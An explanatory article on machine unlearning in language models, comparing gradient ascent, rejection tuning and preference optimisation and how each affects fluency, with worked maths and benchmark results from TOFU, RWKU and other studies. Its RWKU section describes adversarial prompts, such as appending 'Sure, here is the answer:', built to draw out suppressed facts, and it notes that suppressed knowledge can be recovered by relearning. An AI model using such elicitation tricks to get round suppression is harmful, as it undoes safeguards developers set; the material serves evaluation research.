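# Gradient ascent, rejection tuning and direct preference optimisation for suppressing what a language model knows, and their effects on fluency

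## Suppressing knowledge in a language model

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose something it has learned. For a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, this is usually a fact or a passage of text. A developer trains the finished model a little further so that it stops giving out the material. Three common methods are gradient ascent, rejection tuning and direct preference optimisation. Each can also change how the model writes, and in bad cases the model repeats one word or produces gibberish.

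### How a model turns scores into words

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking who wrote "The Origin of Species". "Charles" should be a very likely first token of the answer, and once it has been added, "Darwin" should be the most likely next token. A fact the model has learned therefore appears in its output as a series of high probabilities, and training that suppresses the fact has to lower them.

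The last layer of the network produces a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*, uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 10.3, 7.6 and 9.9. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.5755, 0.0387 and 0.3858. Probabilities always sum to one, so whatever probability a token loses goes to the others. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

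Ordinary training needs a number for how badly the model predicted, and that number is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If the second token was the right one in the toy example, the loss is −ln 0.0387, or about 3.25. A model that gave the right token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. At the other end there is no limit, since the loss grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of several tokens, the loss is the average over the answer:

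$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \ln p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before the $i$-th.

One training step computes this loss on a small batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p_i - 1$ for the right token and $p_i$ for every other token, so the step pushes the right token's logit up and all the others down, with the strongest downward push on the most likely wrong tokens. If the step subtracted the full slope from each toy logit, the logits would become about 9.72, 8.56 and 9.51, and the right token's probability would rise from 4% to 15%. In a real model, the step instead changes billions of parameters, which in turn change the logits. The model uses the same parameters for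 every text, so a step based on one sentence also shifts its predictions for others.

### Why suppress a fact, and why not retrain

Privacy was an early motive for suppressing what a model knows. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still in dispute. The typical case in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather a chatbot did not answer questions about them. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adds two other motives, which are to stop a model from reproducing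 text from copyrighted books such as the Harry Potter novels and to stop an assistant for biologists from helping someone troubleshoot making a biological weapon.

The obvious way to suppress knowledge is to remove the documents that contain it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Bogen and colleagues note that the field calls this the "gold standard", but that the computing is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. If thousands of people each asked for a deletion, a company could have to retrain many times, even if it handled the requests in batches. Nobody can find a fact in the existing model's parameters and delete it like a row in a database. Retraining ensures that the deleted documents had no influence on the new model, but the model may still arrive at the same content by generalising from what remains.

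Methods that need less computation than retraining start from the trained model and aim for the result retraining would have given. The *forget set* contains the texts or question-answer pairs whose content the model should stop producing. The *retain set* contains texts used to preserve or check what it should still know. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as making the original model behave like the *retrained model*, which never saw the forget set in training.

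Training on the forget set alone does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities. Many methods therefore add a *retain term* to the loss, which rewards good performance on the retain set. This term can be the ordinary cross-entropy loss on retain examples, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on them. A weight, written λ in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025), sets how much the retain term counts relative to forgetting. The two aims can conflict, since a model that answered "I don't know" to every prompt would have suppressed the forget set but would be useless.

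### Suppression and removal

A model that no longer states a fact may still contain it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, a benchmark about famous people, test for the title of Stephen King's first novel in two ways. One probe is a plain question, "What is the title of Stephen King's first published novel?" The other is a sentence about King's debut with a gap where the title should stand. The answer to both is "Carrie", and a model can refuse the question and still fill the gap. Across the benchmark this is what tends to happen after rejection tuning: in Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the score on questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, while the score on gaps fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. (The score is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the percentage of the correct answer's words that turn up, in order, in the model's output.)

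*Suppression* means making the model stop stating something, whether or not the knowledge is still in its parameters. *Removal* means taking the knowledge out of the parameters so that nobody can recover it. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from producing information about a person may need only suppression. A developer who publishes the parameters has more reason to want removal, because anyone can then retrain the model, which could bring back suppressed knowledge.

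Relearning tests check whether an unlearned model still holds knowledge by training it on the forgotten text again and measuring how quickly it recovers. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers unlearned part of the TOFU data from Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, and then fine-tuned it on the forget set. After gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or "I do not know" training, the model regained the material rapidly. A model retrained without the forget set learned it more slowly than any of the unlearned models. Any model will learn a text it is trained on, so only this difference in speed suggests that knowledge remained. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which studies models' internal states, supports the same interpretation. It reports that the hidden representations, the numbers passed between layers, keep the knowledge after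 the output has stopped showing it.

Surveys classify these methods either by aim or by result. *SoK* (2025) places gradient ascent among the methods intended to remove knowledge, because it changes the model's parameters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies methods by result and places most gradient-based ones at the level of behavioural suppression. Given the evidence that suppressed knowledge can be recovered, "behavioural suppression" is the safer description of all three methods.

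### Two test beds

Most comparisons of these methods need a shared forget set. The usual one comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto test bed for language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs on topics such as birthplace, parents, books and awards. They fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs, which raised the ROUGE score of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on these questions from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest.

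Because the authors are invented, the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them. The retrained model also takes little compute to produce, since the researchers need only repeat the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten.

TOFU's *forget quality* score measures how closely the unlearned model resembles that retrained one. It starts from a truth ratio for each forget-set question:

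$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of five false answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrased true answer}}$$

with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording it used. A model that knows the fact tends to have a low ratio. The researchers collect the ratios from the unlearned model and from the retrained model and compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the cumulative curves. Forget quality is the p-value of the test, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from one distribution. Above the customary 0.05, the test cannot tell the models apart. A Llama 2 model that has had no unlearning at all scores about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 20-author forget set.

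*Model utility* measures how well the model retains what it should keep. The benchmark tests the model on the retain set, questions about real authors and general world facts, which are progressively less related to the forgotten material, to show how far the damage spreads. For each set, it records the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE score of the generated answer and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, which all lie between zero and one, and a single low score can greatly lower it. If eight of the numbers were 0.9 and the ninth 0.01, the ordinary average would be 0.80, but the harmonic mean would be 0.08.

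TOFU's weakness is that the model learns its facts shallowly and just before the test, in five passes over a small file. A model's knowledge of Stephen King comes from a great many documents. Jin and colleagues built RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, to test unlearning of this more widely sourced knowledge. They chose 200 famous people by Wikipedia page views and kept only probes that Llama 3 answered correctly before any unlearning.

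RWKU's 13,131 forget probes consist of 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts designed to elicit the answer. An adversarial prompt may put the question in Spanish, append "Sure, here is the answer:", or describe the person and ask for the name. Another 11,379 neighbour probes test closely related facts that the model should retain. If the target is Stephen King, the model should no longer be able to name the author of "The Shining" but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. Utility tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, trivia and fluency. RWKU scores fluency by how varied the short word sequences in the output are.

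RWKU supplies no forget corpus, only the person's name and the original model. Jin and colleagues argue that supplying the sensitive texts again would risk a second leak, and that finding every training document that taught the model about a famous person is infeasible. They instead have the model write descriptions of the person and use those as the forget set. Because RWKU tests knowledge of real people in existing models, it has no retrained model for comparison, such as a copy of Llama 3 trained without text about Stephen King. It can therefore measure how far a score fell but not how far it should have fallen.

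### The three methods

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step on the forget set (the texts to be suppressed), so the prediction loss on those texts rises instead of falling. Rejection tuning keeps the ordinary step but changes the data, pairing forget-set questions with answers such as "I do not know". Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers to the same question. It makes the preferred answer, either a refusal or an invented fact, more likely relative to the forget-set answer, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model. Its variant, negative preference optimisation, drops the preferred answer and only makes the forget-set answer less likely.

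## What fluency is and how it is measured

Fluency is the degree to which a text reads as well-formed, connected language, whether or not it is true. If someone asks a model for Stephen King's first novel, the reply "His first novel was *Emma*" is fluent but wrong, and "Paris is the capital of France" is fluent and true but irrelevant. "Carrie novel the Carrie first" contains the right answer but is not fluent. Fluency is also different from variety. A contract can repeat the same phrases throughout and still read well, while random words from a dictionary repeat very little and make no sense.

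Unlearning research needs a separate measure of fluency because the usual tests of forgetting score gibberish as perfect forgetting. For example, a meaningless fragment that contains none of the correct answer's words has a ROUGE-L recall of zero. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) rank methods by the model's utility on material it should keep, divided by the average of its ROUGE and probability scores on the forget set. Unreadable replies to forget-set questions lower the divisor and so raise the score, as long as replies to other questions stay readable.

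Measures of fluency count word sequences, use a language model's probabilities or rely on a reader's judgement. Four sample replies show how these measures differ: the fragment "narr" repeated 200 times, the refusal "I do not know the answer", a fluent reply of 200 words, and the same 200 words in shuffled order. The figures hold if no word pair recurs within the fluent reply or within the shuffled one, and if an undamaged model calculates the perplexity.

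| Reply | N-gram entropy | Repeated word pairs | Perplexity | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "narr" 200 times | 0 bits | 99.5% | close to 1 | no |
| "I do not know the answer" | 2.0 to 2.3 bits | 0% | low | yes |
| Fluent reply | 7.6 bits | 0% | moderate | yes |
| Shuffled reply | 7.6 bits | 0% | very high | no |

### Entropy and repetition rates

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. N-gram entropy measures how evenly a text spreads over different n-grams:

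$$H_n = -\sum_g f_n(g)\,\log_2 f_n(g)$$

where $f_n(g)$ is the share of the text's n-grams that are identical to $g$. RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, uses a weighted average of the two-word and three-word entropies as its fluency score:

$$\text{fluency} = w_2H_2 + w_3H_3$$

Jin and colleagues do not state the weights or the unit. Their unmodified Llama 3 scores 705.8, which would fit an average of about 7.06 bits multiplied by 100. As long as the weights add up to one, they make little difference for the four sample replies.

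The repeated fragment has only one distinct word pair and one distinct three-word sequence, so both entropies are zero. The refusal has five different word pairs, each making up a fifth of the total, so $H_2$ is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Its four different three-word sequences give an $H_3$ of 2 bits. In the fluent reply, 199 different pairs give 7.64 bits and 198 different three-word sequences give 7.63. Shuffling the words does not change either value. In real prose, pairs such as "of the" recur and lower the entropy a little, so shuffling can improve the score by breaking them up.

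Longer replies therefore tend to have higher entropy. Doubling the length of a text without repetition adds about one bit, or roughly 100 points on RWKU's apparent scale. RWKU calculates the score on replies to general instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to a chatbot. If a model that scores 700 began to answer a quarter of these requests with the six-word refusal, its average would fall to about 580, although every reply would still be readable. Rejection-tuned Llama 3 scores 588, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether its replies became shorter or more repetitive.

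The measure also misses some repetition. If a model writes the fluent 200-word passage twice, each word pair occurs twice as often in a text twice as long, so the entropy stays at about 7.6 bits. A repetition rate, the share of n-grams that have appeared earlier in the text, handles this case better. It would be about 50% for the doubled passage and 99.5% for "narr". It does not penalise the refusal for being short, but it is still zero for the shuffled words.

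In real experiments, a nearly useless model can also have higher n-gram entropy than a moderately damaged one. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unlearning methods at several learning rates (the size of each training step) on a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. It reports n-gram entropy on AlpacaEval in a column headed "Rep.", where a high number means little repetition. It also reports a quality score from a judge model that compared the replies with those of the untouched model, where 50 means equally good. At one learning rate, negative preference optimisation (NPO) had an entropy of 551 and a quality score of 31.5. RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction, had a slightly higher entropy of 566 at its highest learning rate, but a quality score of 3.6. The quality score covers helpfulness as well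 as fluency, so the gap may not be due to fluency alone.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is, on average, by each token of a text. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss $\ell$:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{\ell}$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Researchers calculate perplexity either on the unlearned model's own replies or on ordinary human-written text.

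When perplexity is measured on a model's own replies, loops get the best scores. Suppose the first "narr" has a probability of one in a thousand, and each of the 199 repetitions has a probability of 0.99 because the model has picked up the pattern. The average loss is then 0.045 and the perplexity 1.05, close to the minimum of 1. Fluent prose scores worse because many of its words have several reasonable alternatives. Perplexity therefore misses the loop, which entropy detects, but it can detect the shuffled reply that entropy misses, because an undamaged model would give that reply a very high perplexity.

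Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, found the same problem in unlearned models. They taught Llama 2 a set of question-answer pairs from KnowUnDo, in which GPT-4 had invented people and their private details, and then unlearned some of the pairs. They calculated the perplexity of the replies and had GPT-4o rate their fluency from 1 to 5. The table shows gradient ascent and NPO with each kind of retain term, either the cross-entropy loss or the penalty for departing from the original model's predictions (the "matching term"). Xu and colleagues' own method, ReLearn, trains the model on harmless replacement answers.

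| Method | Forget set: perplexity | Forget set: fluency | Retain set: perplexity | Retain set: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 8.60 | 4.90 | 7.46 | 4.99 |
| Gradient ascent, cross-entropy term | 1.33 | 1.01 | 27.61 | 1.39 |
| Gradient ascent, matching term | 43.71 | 1.20 | 24.20 | 3.19 |
| NPO, cross-entropy term | 1.46 | 1.12 | 6.33 | 3.76 |
| NPO, matching term | 27.08 | 4.65 | 19.32 | 4.75 |
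| ReLearn | 13.23 | 4.94 | 7.18 | 4.99 |

GPT-4o gave gradient ascent with the cross-entropy term the lowest fluency rating in the table, although its perplexity of 1.33 would make it the most fluent model on the forget set, well ahead of the untouched one. Repetitive text can have low perplexity. Asked how fans could reach Priya Gupta, one of the invented people, a gradient ascent model repeated the word "at" over and over, for a perplexity of 1.22. The ReLearn model answered with a grammatical but evasive sentence about established communication channels, which had a perplexity of 46.74.

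A high perplexity is also an unreliable sign of damage. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Gradient ascent with the cross-entropy term had a perplexity above a million on the forget set and a fluency rating of 1.15, so this time high perplexity did coincide with unreadable text. But NPO with the matching term had a perplexity above ten trillion on the retain set, where GPT-4o rated its fluency at 4.88. A few extreme replies could produce such an average. If 199 replies have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of two billion, the mean is about ten million. The median would be a better summary, although it would not correct the low perplexity scores that loops receive.

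Calculating perplexity on ordinary text avoids the problem with loops, because the model does not generate the text. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 texts from a collection of educational web pages and measured how well two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, predicted them after unlearning. They report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss. One of the methods, SeUL, is a variant of gradient ascent that reverses the training loss only on chosen spans of each sentence.

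Unmodified GPT-2 XL had a log perplexity of 2.66, or a perplexity of about 14. Wang and colleagues applied SeUL to three collections of facts, of which the model knew 1,212, 3,680 and 26,896 respectively. Its log perplexity rose to 2.69, 10.82 and 96.95. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.82, so after the second collection the model predicted ordinary English no better than chance. After the third it did far worse than chance, giving the right tokens almost no probability. The first two collections barely changed GPT-J's log perplexity, which went from 2.31 to 2.34 and 2.33, but the third raised it to 121.94. Two methods that edit selected layers directly never raised either model's log perplexity by more than 0.11.

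This test detects general damage well but is much less informative about damage that appears only on certain prompts, since a thousand web pages may contain nothing like the forget-set questions. It also gives the model the correct preceding words at every step, whereas a model generating its own text must continue from any bad tokens it has already produced.

### The Linguistic Score

Xu and colleagues proposed a combined measure, the Linguistic Score, to make up for perplexity's failure on loops. They took the idea from research on how Alzheimer's disease changes people's language, which uses two older measures of vocabulary. For a reply with $N$ words, $V$ different words and $V_1$ words that occur only once, these are Brunet's Index and Honoré's Statistic:

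$$BI = N^{V^{-0.165}} \qquad HS = \frac{100\log N}{1 - V_1/V}$$

A low Brunet's Index and a high Honoré's Statistic both indicate a rich vocabulary. The Linguistic Score is the harmonic mean of three terms:

$$LS = \text{HM}\big(\sigma(-\log PPL),\ \sigma(-\log BI),\ \sigma(\log HS)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between zero and one. With natural logarithms, $\sigma(-\log x)$ equals $1/(1+x)$, and the whole formula reduces to

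$$LS = \frac{3}{3 + PPL + BI + 1/HS}$$

Honoré's Statistic is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so its term is close to zero. In practice the score depends on the sum of perplexity and Brunet's Index.

This corrects the worst error. The reply that repeats "at" has a Brunet's Index of 128 because it contains only one distinct word, so it scores 0.02 despite its very low perplexity. The untouched model's reply to the same question, with a perplexity of 7.43 and an index of 8.34, scores 0.16. However, ReLearn's evasive sentence scores only 0.05 because its perplexity of 46.74 still lowers its score.

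On Gemma 2, the score ranked the models in the wrong order. Gradient ascent with the matching term scored 0.13 on the forget set and ReLearn scored 0.08, but GPT-4o rated their fluency at 1.04 and 4.87 respectively. The gradient ascent model's replies were unreadable, but neither part of the formula reflected this. Its perplexity was 12.34, close to the untouched model's 9.97.

Length affects this measure in the opposite direction from entropy. The six-word refusal has a Brunet's Index of 3.8, while a 200-word reply with 120 different words has an index of about 11. If the perplexities are equal, the refusal gets the higher Linguistic Score. Honoré's Statistic is undefined for the refusal because every word occurs once, which makes the formula divide by zero.

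### Ratings by people and judge models

Human readers can judge fluency separately from length, variety and predictability, which the automatic measures mix together. Xu and colleagues asked three volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5 without telling them which model had written each one. The untouched model scored 5.00 for fluency, ReLearn 4.90, NPO 1.18 and gradient ascent 1.02. These differences are very large, though there were only three raters. NPO and gradient ascent were both used with the cross-entropy retain term and SURE, an add-on that restricts training to the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. On the forget set, GPT-4o gave the same configurations almost the same ratings as the volunteers did, with 1.11 for NPO and 1.01 for gradient ascent.

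Scores on general-ability tests barely fell despite this damage. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 0.4516 to 0.4423 after gradient ascent and to 0.4432 after NPO. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.1903 to 0.1857 after gradient ascent and to 0.1796 after NPO. MMLU is a poor test of fluency because a model can pick the right option without writing a sentence. The mathematics result suggests that these models still worked on prompts far from the forget set. If so, they had not reached collapse, the state in which a model gives unreadable output to almost any prompt. But the damage extended beyond the forget set, since GPT-4o rated the same gradient ascent model's fluency at only 1.44 on retain-set questions, which resemble the forget-set questions in style and subject.

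Peleg and colleagues asked readers a simpler question, which was whether an answer was gibberish. They showed 14 people answers to forget-set questions from several unlearned versions of Llama 3.2. The researchers told participants to ignore whether an answer was correct and to accept refusals and false statements as long as they were readable. An answer that contained the right fact but was very hard to understand counted as gibberish. All 14 participants judged the same ten answers, and three judged each of the others.

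The participants agreed unusually often. All of them gave the same verdict on nine of the ten shared answers, and the three readers were unanimous on 95.9% of the rest. The judge model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, differed from the human verdict on 4 of 278 answers, which supports using it to label the much larger set of answers in the full experiment.

Finer judgements were much less reliable. The same participants also chose the better of two replies to a general instruction, and where three people judged a pair, they all agreed only 54.1% of the time. The judge model also gave inconsistent verdicts in 55.3% of cases when Peleg and colleagues swapped the order of the replies, excluding those it called a tie both times. They therefore counted a win only when the judge chose the same reply in both orders. A yes-or-no question about gibberish gives more reliable results, but it does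 not distinguish slightly clumsy prose from good prose. The answers were also at most 50 tokens long, so any loop that would have started later was not counted.

In the full experiment, the researchers had Llama 3.2 unlearn four topics one after another, including the *Challenger* disaster and the Salem witch trials. The gibberish rate on forget-set questions was 0.4% for the untouched model, 84.1% after gradient ascent with a retain term and 25.3% after NPO with a retain term. On n-gram entropy, however, gradient ascent was closer to the untouched model, scoring 722 against the untouched model's 752, while NPO scored 600.

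The two measures used different prompts, which probably explains much of the conflict. The gibberish rate comes from questions about the suppressed topics, and the entropy comes from AlpacaEval's general instructions. On those general instructions, the judge model also gave gradient ascent a higher quality score than NPO (47.4 against 37.5). In this experiment, gradient ascent did most of its damage on the suppressed topics, while NPO left more readable answers there but did more harm to ordinary replies.

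## Gradient ascent and why it does not stop

Gradient ascent's unreadable answers in that experiment stem from its loss function, which is the ordinary prediction loss $\ell$, averaged over the forget set $D_f$, with the sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_f}\big[\ell(q,a)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over question-answer pairs. Zhang and colleagues give the usual rationale, which is that training on a text lowered its loss, so raising the loss again should roughly undo that training.

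### Why ascent does not reverse training

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and its loss is θ²/2, so the slope is θ, and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary training step from θ = 1 leads to 0.9. An ascent step from there leads to 0.99 rather than back to 1, because it uses the slope at 0.9. A second ascent step leads to 1.089, beyond the starting point, because nothing in the loss marks where training began.

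The mismatch is larger in a language model, because the original training mixed the forget set with a vast number of other texts. Each step started from the parameters left by earlier steps, so the slope on a forget-set text now differs from the slopes training followed when the model learned that text. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also concludes that ascent is not an inverse of the original training.

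Retraining and ascent also have different objectives. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, split the original training loss into a retain part $R$ and a forget part $F$. The original training minimised $R + F$, and retraining without the forget set minimises $R$ alone. Gradient ascent with a retain term minimises $R - \rho F$, where $\rho > 0$ sets the strength of the ascent. Ascent therefore trains the model to predict the forget set badly, whereas a retrained model would still predict many of its words correctly despite never having seen it.

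Zhao and colleagues work out exactly where each method ends for linear regression. Ascent with no retain term, limited only by a penalty on large parameters, either does not converge or ends at a solution that depends only on the forget data and keeps nothing the model learned from the retain set. Language models are far more complicated, but the ascent objective still leaves out the retain set. Other knowledge survives only because training starts from a model that has it and stops before moving too far away.

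### The first experiments on language models

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) introduced gradient ascent as a way to make language models forget particular texts. The researchers used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model, and chose 200-token passages from its training data that attackers can extract fairly easily. They stopped training when the model reproduced these passages no better than it did an average passage it had never seen. They measured this by the share of tokens the model predicted correctly and by how much of the passage it produced when given the beginning.

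The table shows the effect of forgetting 32 passages at once, averaged over five random selections. Each pass over the passages was a single training step.

| Parameters | Steps | Nine classification tests (accuracy) | Four dialogue tests (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.2 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.8 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.8 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

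The largest model was almost unharmed, and Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at unlearning. The dialogue tests, which require the model to write, showed damage in the 1.3-billion-parameter model that the classification tests did not. The dialogue score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's words and a reference reply, so a low score can mean an irrelevant reply as well as a garbled one. Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on which passages were forgotten. The smallest model's dialogue score was 7.1 after forgetting one set of 32 passages and 0.0 after another.

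In one sample from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, unlearning made a passage safe from extraction but left the output barely readable. Before unlearning, the model could continue a publisher's list of office addresses word for word. Afterwards it gave the Canadian address, then produced lines such as "Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome" and ran several copies of the word "Publishers" together.

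Perplexity on ordinary text also rose, although the larger models' classification scores stayed about as high as before. Jang and colleagues suggest that ascent had flattened the token probabilities but mostly left the same token as the most likely one. A multiple-choice test would not detect this change.

Forgetting more passages at once did much more harm. With 128 passages, the average classification score fell from 49.8 to 44.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 52.3 to 44.4 for the largest. When Jang and colleagues split the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and had the model forget one group after another, the scores barely changed. The later groups needed only one or two training passes, perhaps because the passages resembled one another.

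*Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports, in contrast, that earlier methods degraded the model significantly over successive rounds of unlearning. Four rounds, each with its own stopping test, may have been too few to show this degradation. A company that handles deletion requests for years would run many more.

### The push on each token

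The logits show why gradient ascent needs a stopping test at all. For a forget-set token $y$ with probability $p_y$, the slopes of the log-probability are those of the ordinary loss with the signs reversed:

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ln p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

Since $\ln p_y = z_y - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, raising $z_y$ by a small amount adds that amount to $\ln p_y$ directly and subtracts $p_y$ times as much through the sum, so the first slope is $1 - p_y$. An ascent step moves against these slopes, so it lowers the logit of the forget-set token in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability.

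In ordinary training, $1 - p_y$ approaches zero as the right token's probability approaches one, so training slows down by itself. Gradient ascent moves the probability towards zero, so $1 - p_y$ grows towards one. It is 0.1 when the token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model has already stopped producing.

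Suppose we want to suppress the first token in the toy vocabulary from earlier, with logits of 10.3, 7.6 and 9.9, and each step subtracts the full slope. The token's probability falls from 58% to 38%, 16%, 4% and 0.6% over four steps, and nearly all the freed probability goes to the strongest competitor. Meanwhile, the push on the first token's logit grows from 0.42 to 0.99. The model would then almost never produce the token, but each further step would still lower its logit by about one and raise the competitor's by about one, so the prediction loss would keep rising by about two per step without limit.

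The prediction loss has no upper limit, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}$ has no minimum at which gradient ascent would stop. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier, the gradient on an already forgotten example keeps a constant size, which lets the model move away from its starting point at a constant speed.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same behaviour through the parameters instead of the logits. By the chain rule,

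$$\nabla_\theta \ln p_y = \frac{1}{p_y}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_y$$

The factor $1/p_y$ is called the inverse confidence. It is 1.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 100 for one with a probability of 0.01, so it gives the most weight to tokens that the model has already forgotten. The push on the token's logit still never exceeds one, because the slope of the probability with respect to that logit is $p_y(1-p_y)$, and multiplying it by $1/p_y$ leaves $1-p_y$. Without the factor, the push would fade as the probability approached zero, and training would come to a halt.

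Wang and colleagues therefore multiply each token's log-probability by a power of its own probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_i p_i^{\,\alpha}\,\ln p_i\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token of the text, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as $p_i$ decreases. This method is called weighted gradient ascent. If each step treats the weight as a constant, the size of the gradient with respect to the token's logit becomes $p_i^{\,\alpha}(1-p_i)$. The table compares the two methods for α = 1.

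| Probability of the token | Inverse confidence | Push, gradient ascent | Push, weighted gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

To test the effect of this weighting, Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 unlearn ten of the TOFU authors in about 60 steps. At each step they compared the direction of the unlearning gradient with the direction that would improve the model on other data. Under plain gradient ascent, the estimated harm to other data tracked the effect on the forget set and reached a similar size. It was worst between steps 20 and 40, and later shrank only because little was left to damage. With the weighting, the harm to other data was much smaller than the effect on the forget set.

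Wang and colleagues compare the weighting to early stopping, and add that plain gradient ascent can also do more good than harm if it is stopped early enough. This implies that the later steps cause most of the harm.

### Ordinary words

The loss covers every token of a forget-set text, including those that have nothing to do with the fact. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) ran into this problem in *Who's Harry Potter?*, when they tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. In their example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". A reader who had never heard of the books could supply it, since the name stands at the start of the sentence. Lowering its probability makes the model unlearn the meaning of "my name is", as Eldan and Russinovich put it, and does not remove knowledge of the books.

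They argue that most tokens in the books are like this. Even the short answer "His first novel was *Carrie*" contains four ordinary words and only one that states the fact. A model that has memorised the answer gives all five a high probability, so the size of the push does not distinguish the title from the words around it. The pushes on "was" and "first" start small, but these words recur across the forget set, and the pushes accumulate in the same parameters. Once the words' probabilities begin to fall, the pushes grow.

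Gradient ascent can also be slow to remove a fact that the model knows well. Given the words "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama 2 puts almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". Eldan and Russinovich point out that reversing the loss on "Ron" would take a great many steps to displace it as the most likely token, because the gradient is small when the probability is high. The most likely token would then become "Hermione". They instead trained the model on generic replacements for such words.

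Jang and colleagues' measurements show roughly how much of a text a model can predict without having seen it. Their largest model predicted 93% of the tokens correctly in the passages it was to forget, and 34% in passages it had never seen. Grammar, common phrases and widely known facts are enough to predict that third. Ascent that pushes accuracy far below 34% therefore weakens abilities that the model needs for any text. In one of the five runs with 128 passages, accuracy on the forgotten passages fell to 16.5%, and the average classification score fell to 34.8, the lowest of the five. But in another run, accuracy on the forgotten passages fell only to 31.1%, and the classification score still fell to 38.7, so pushing accuracy too low does not explain all the damage.

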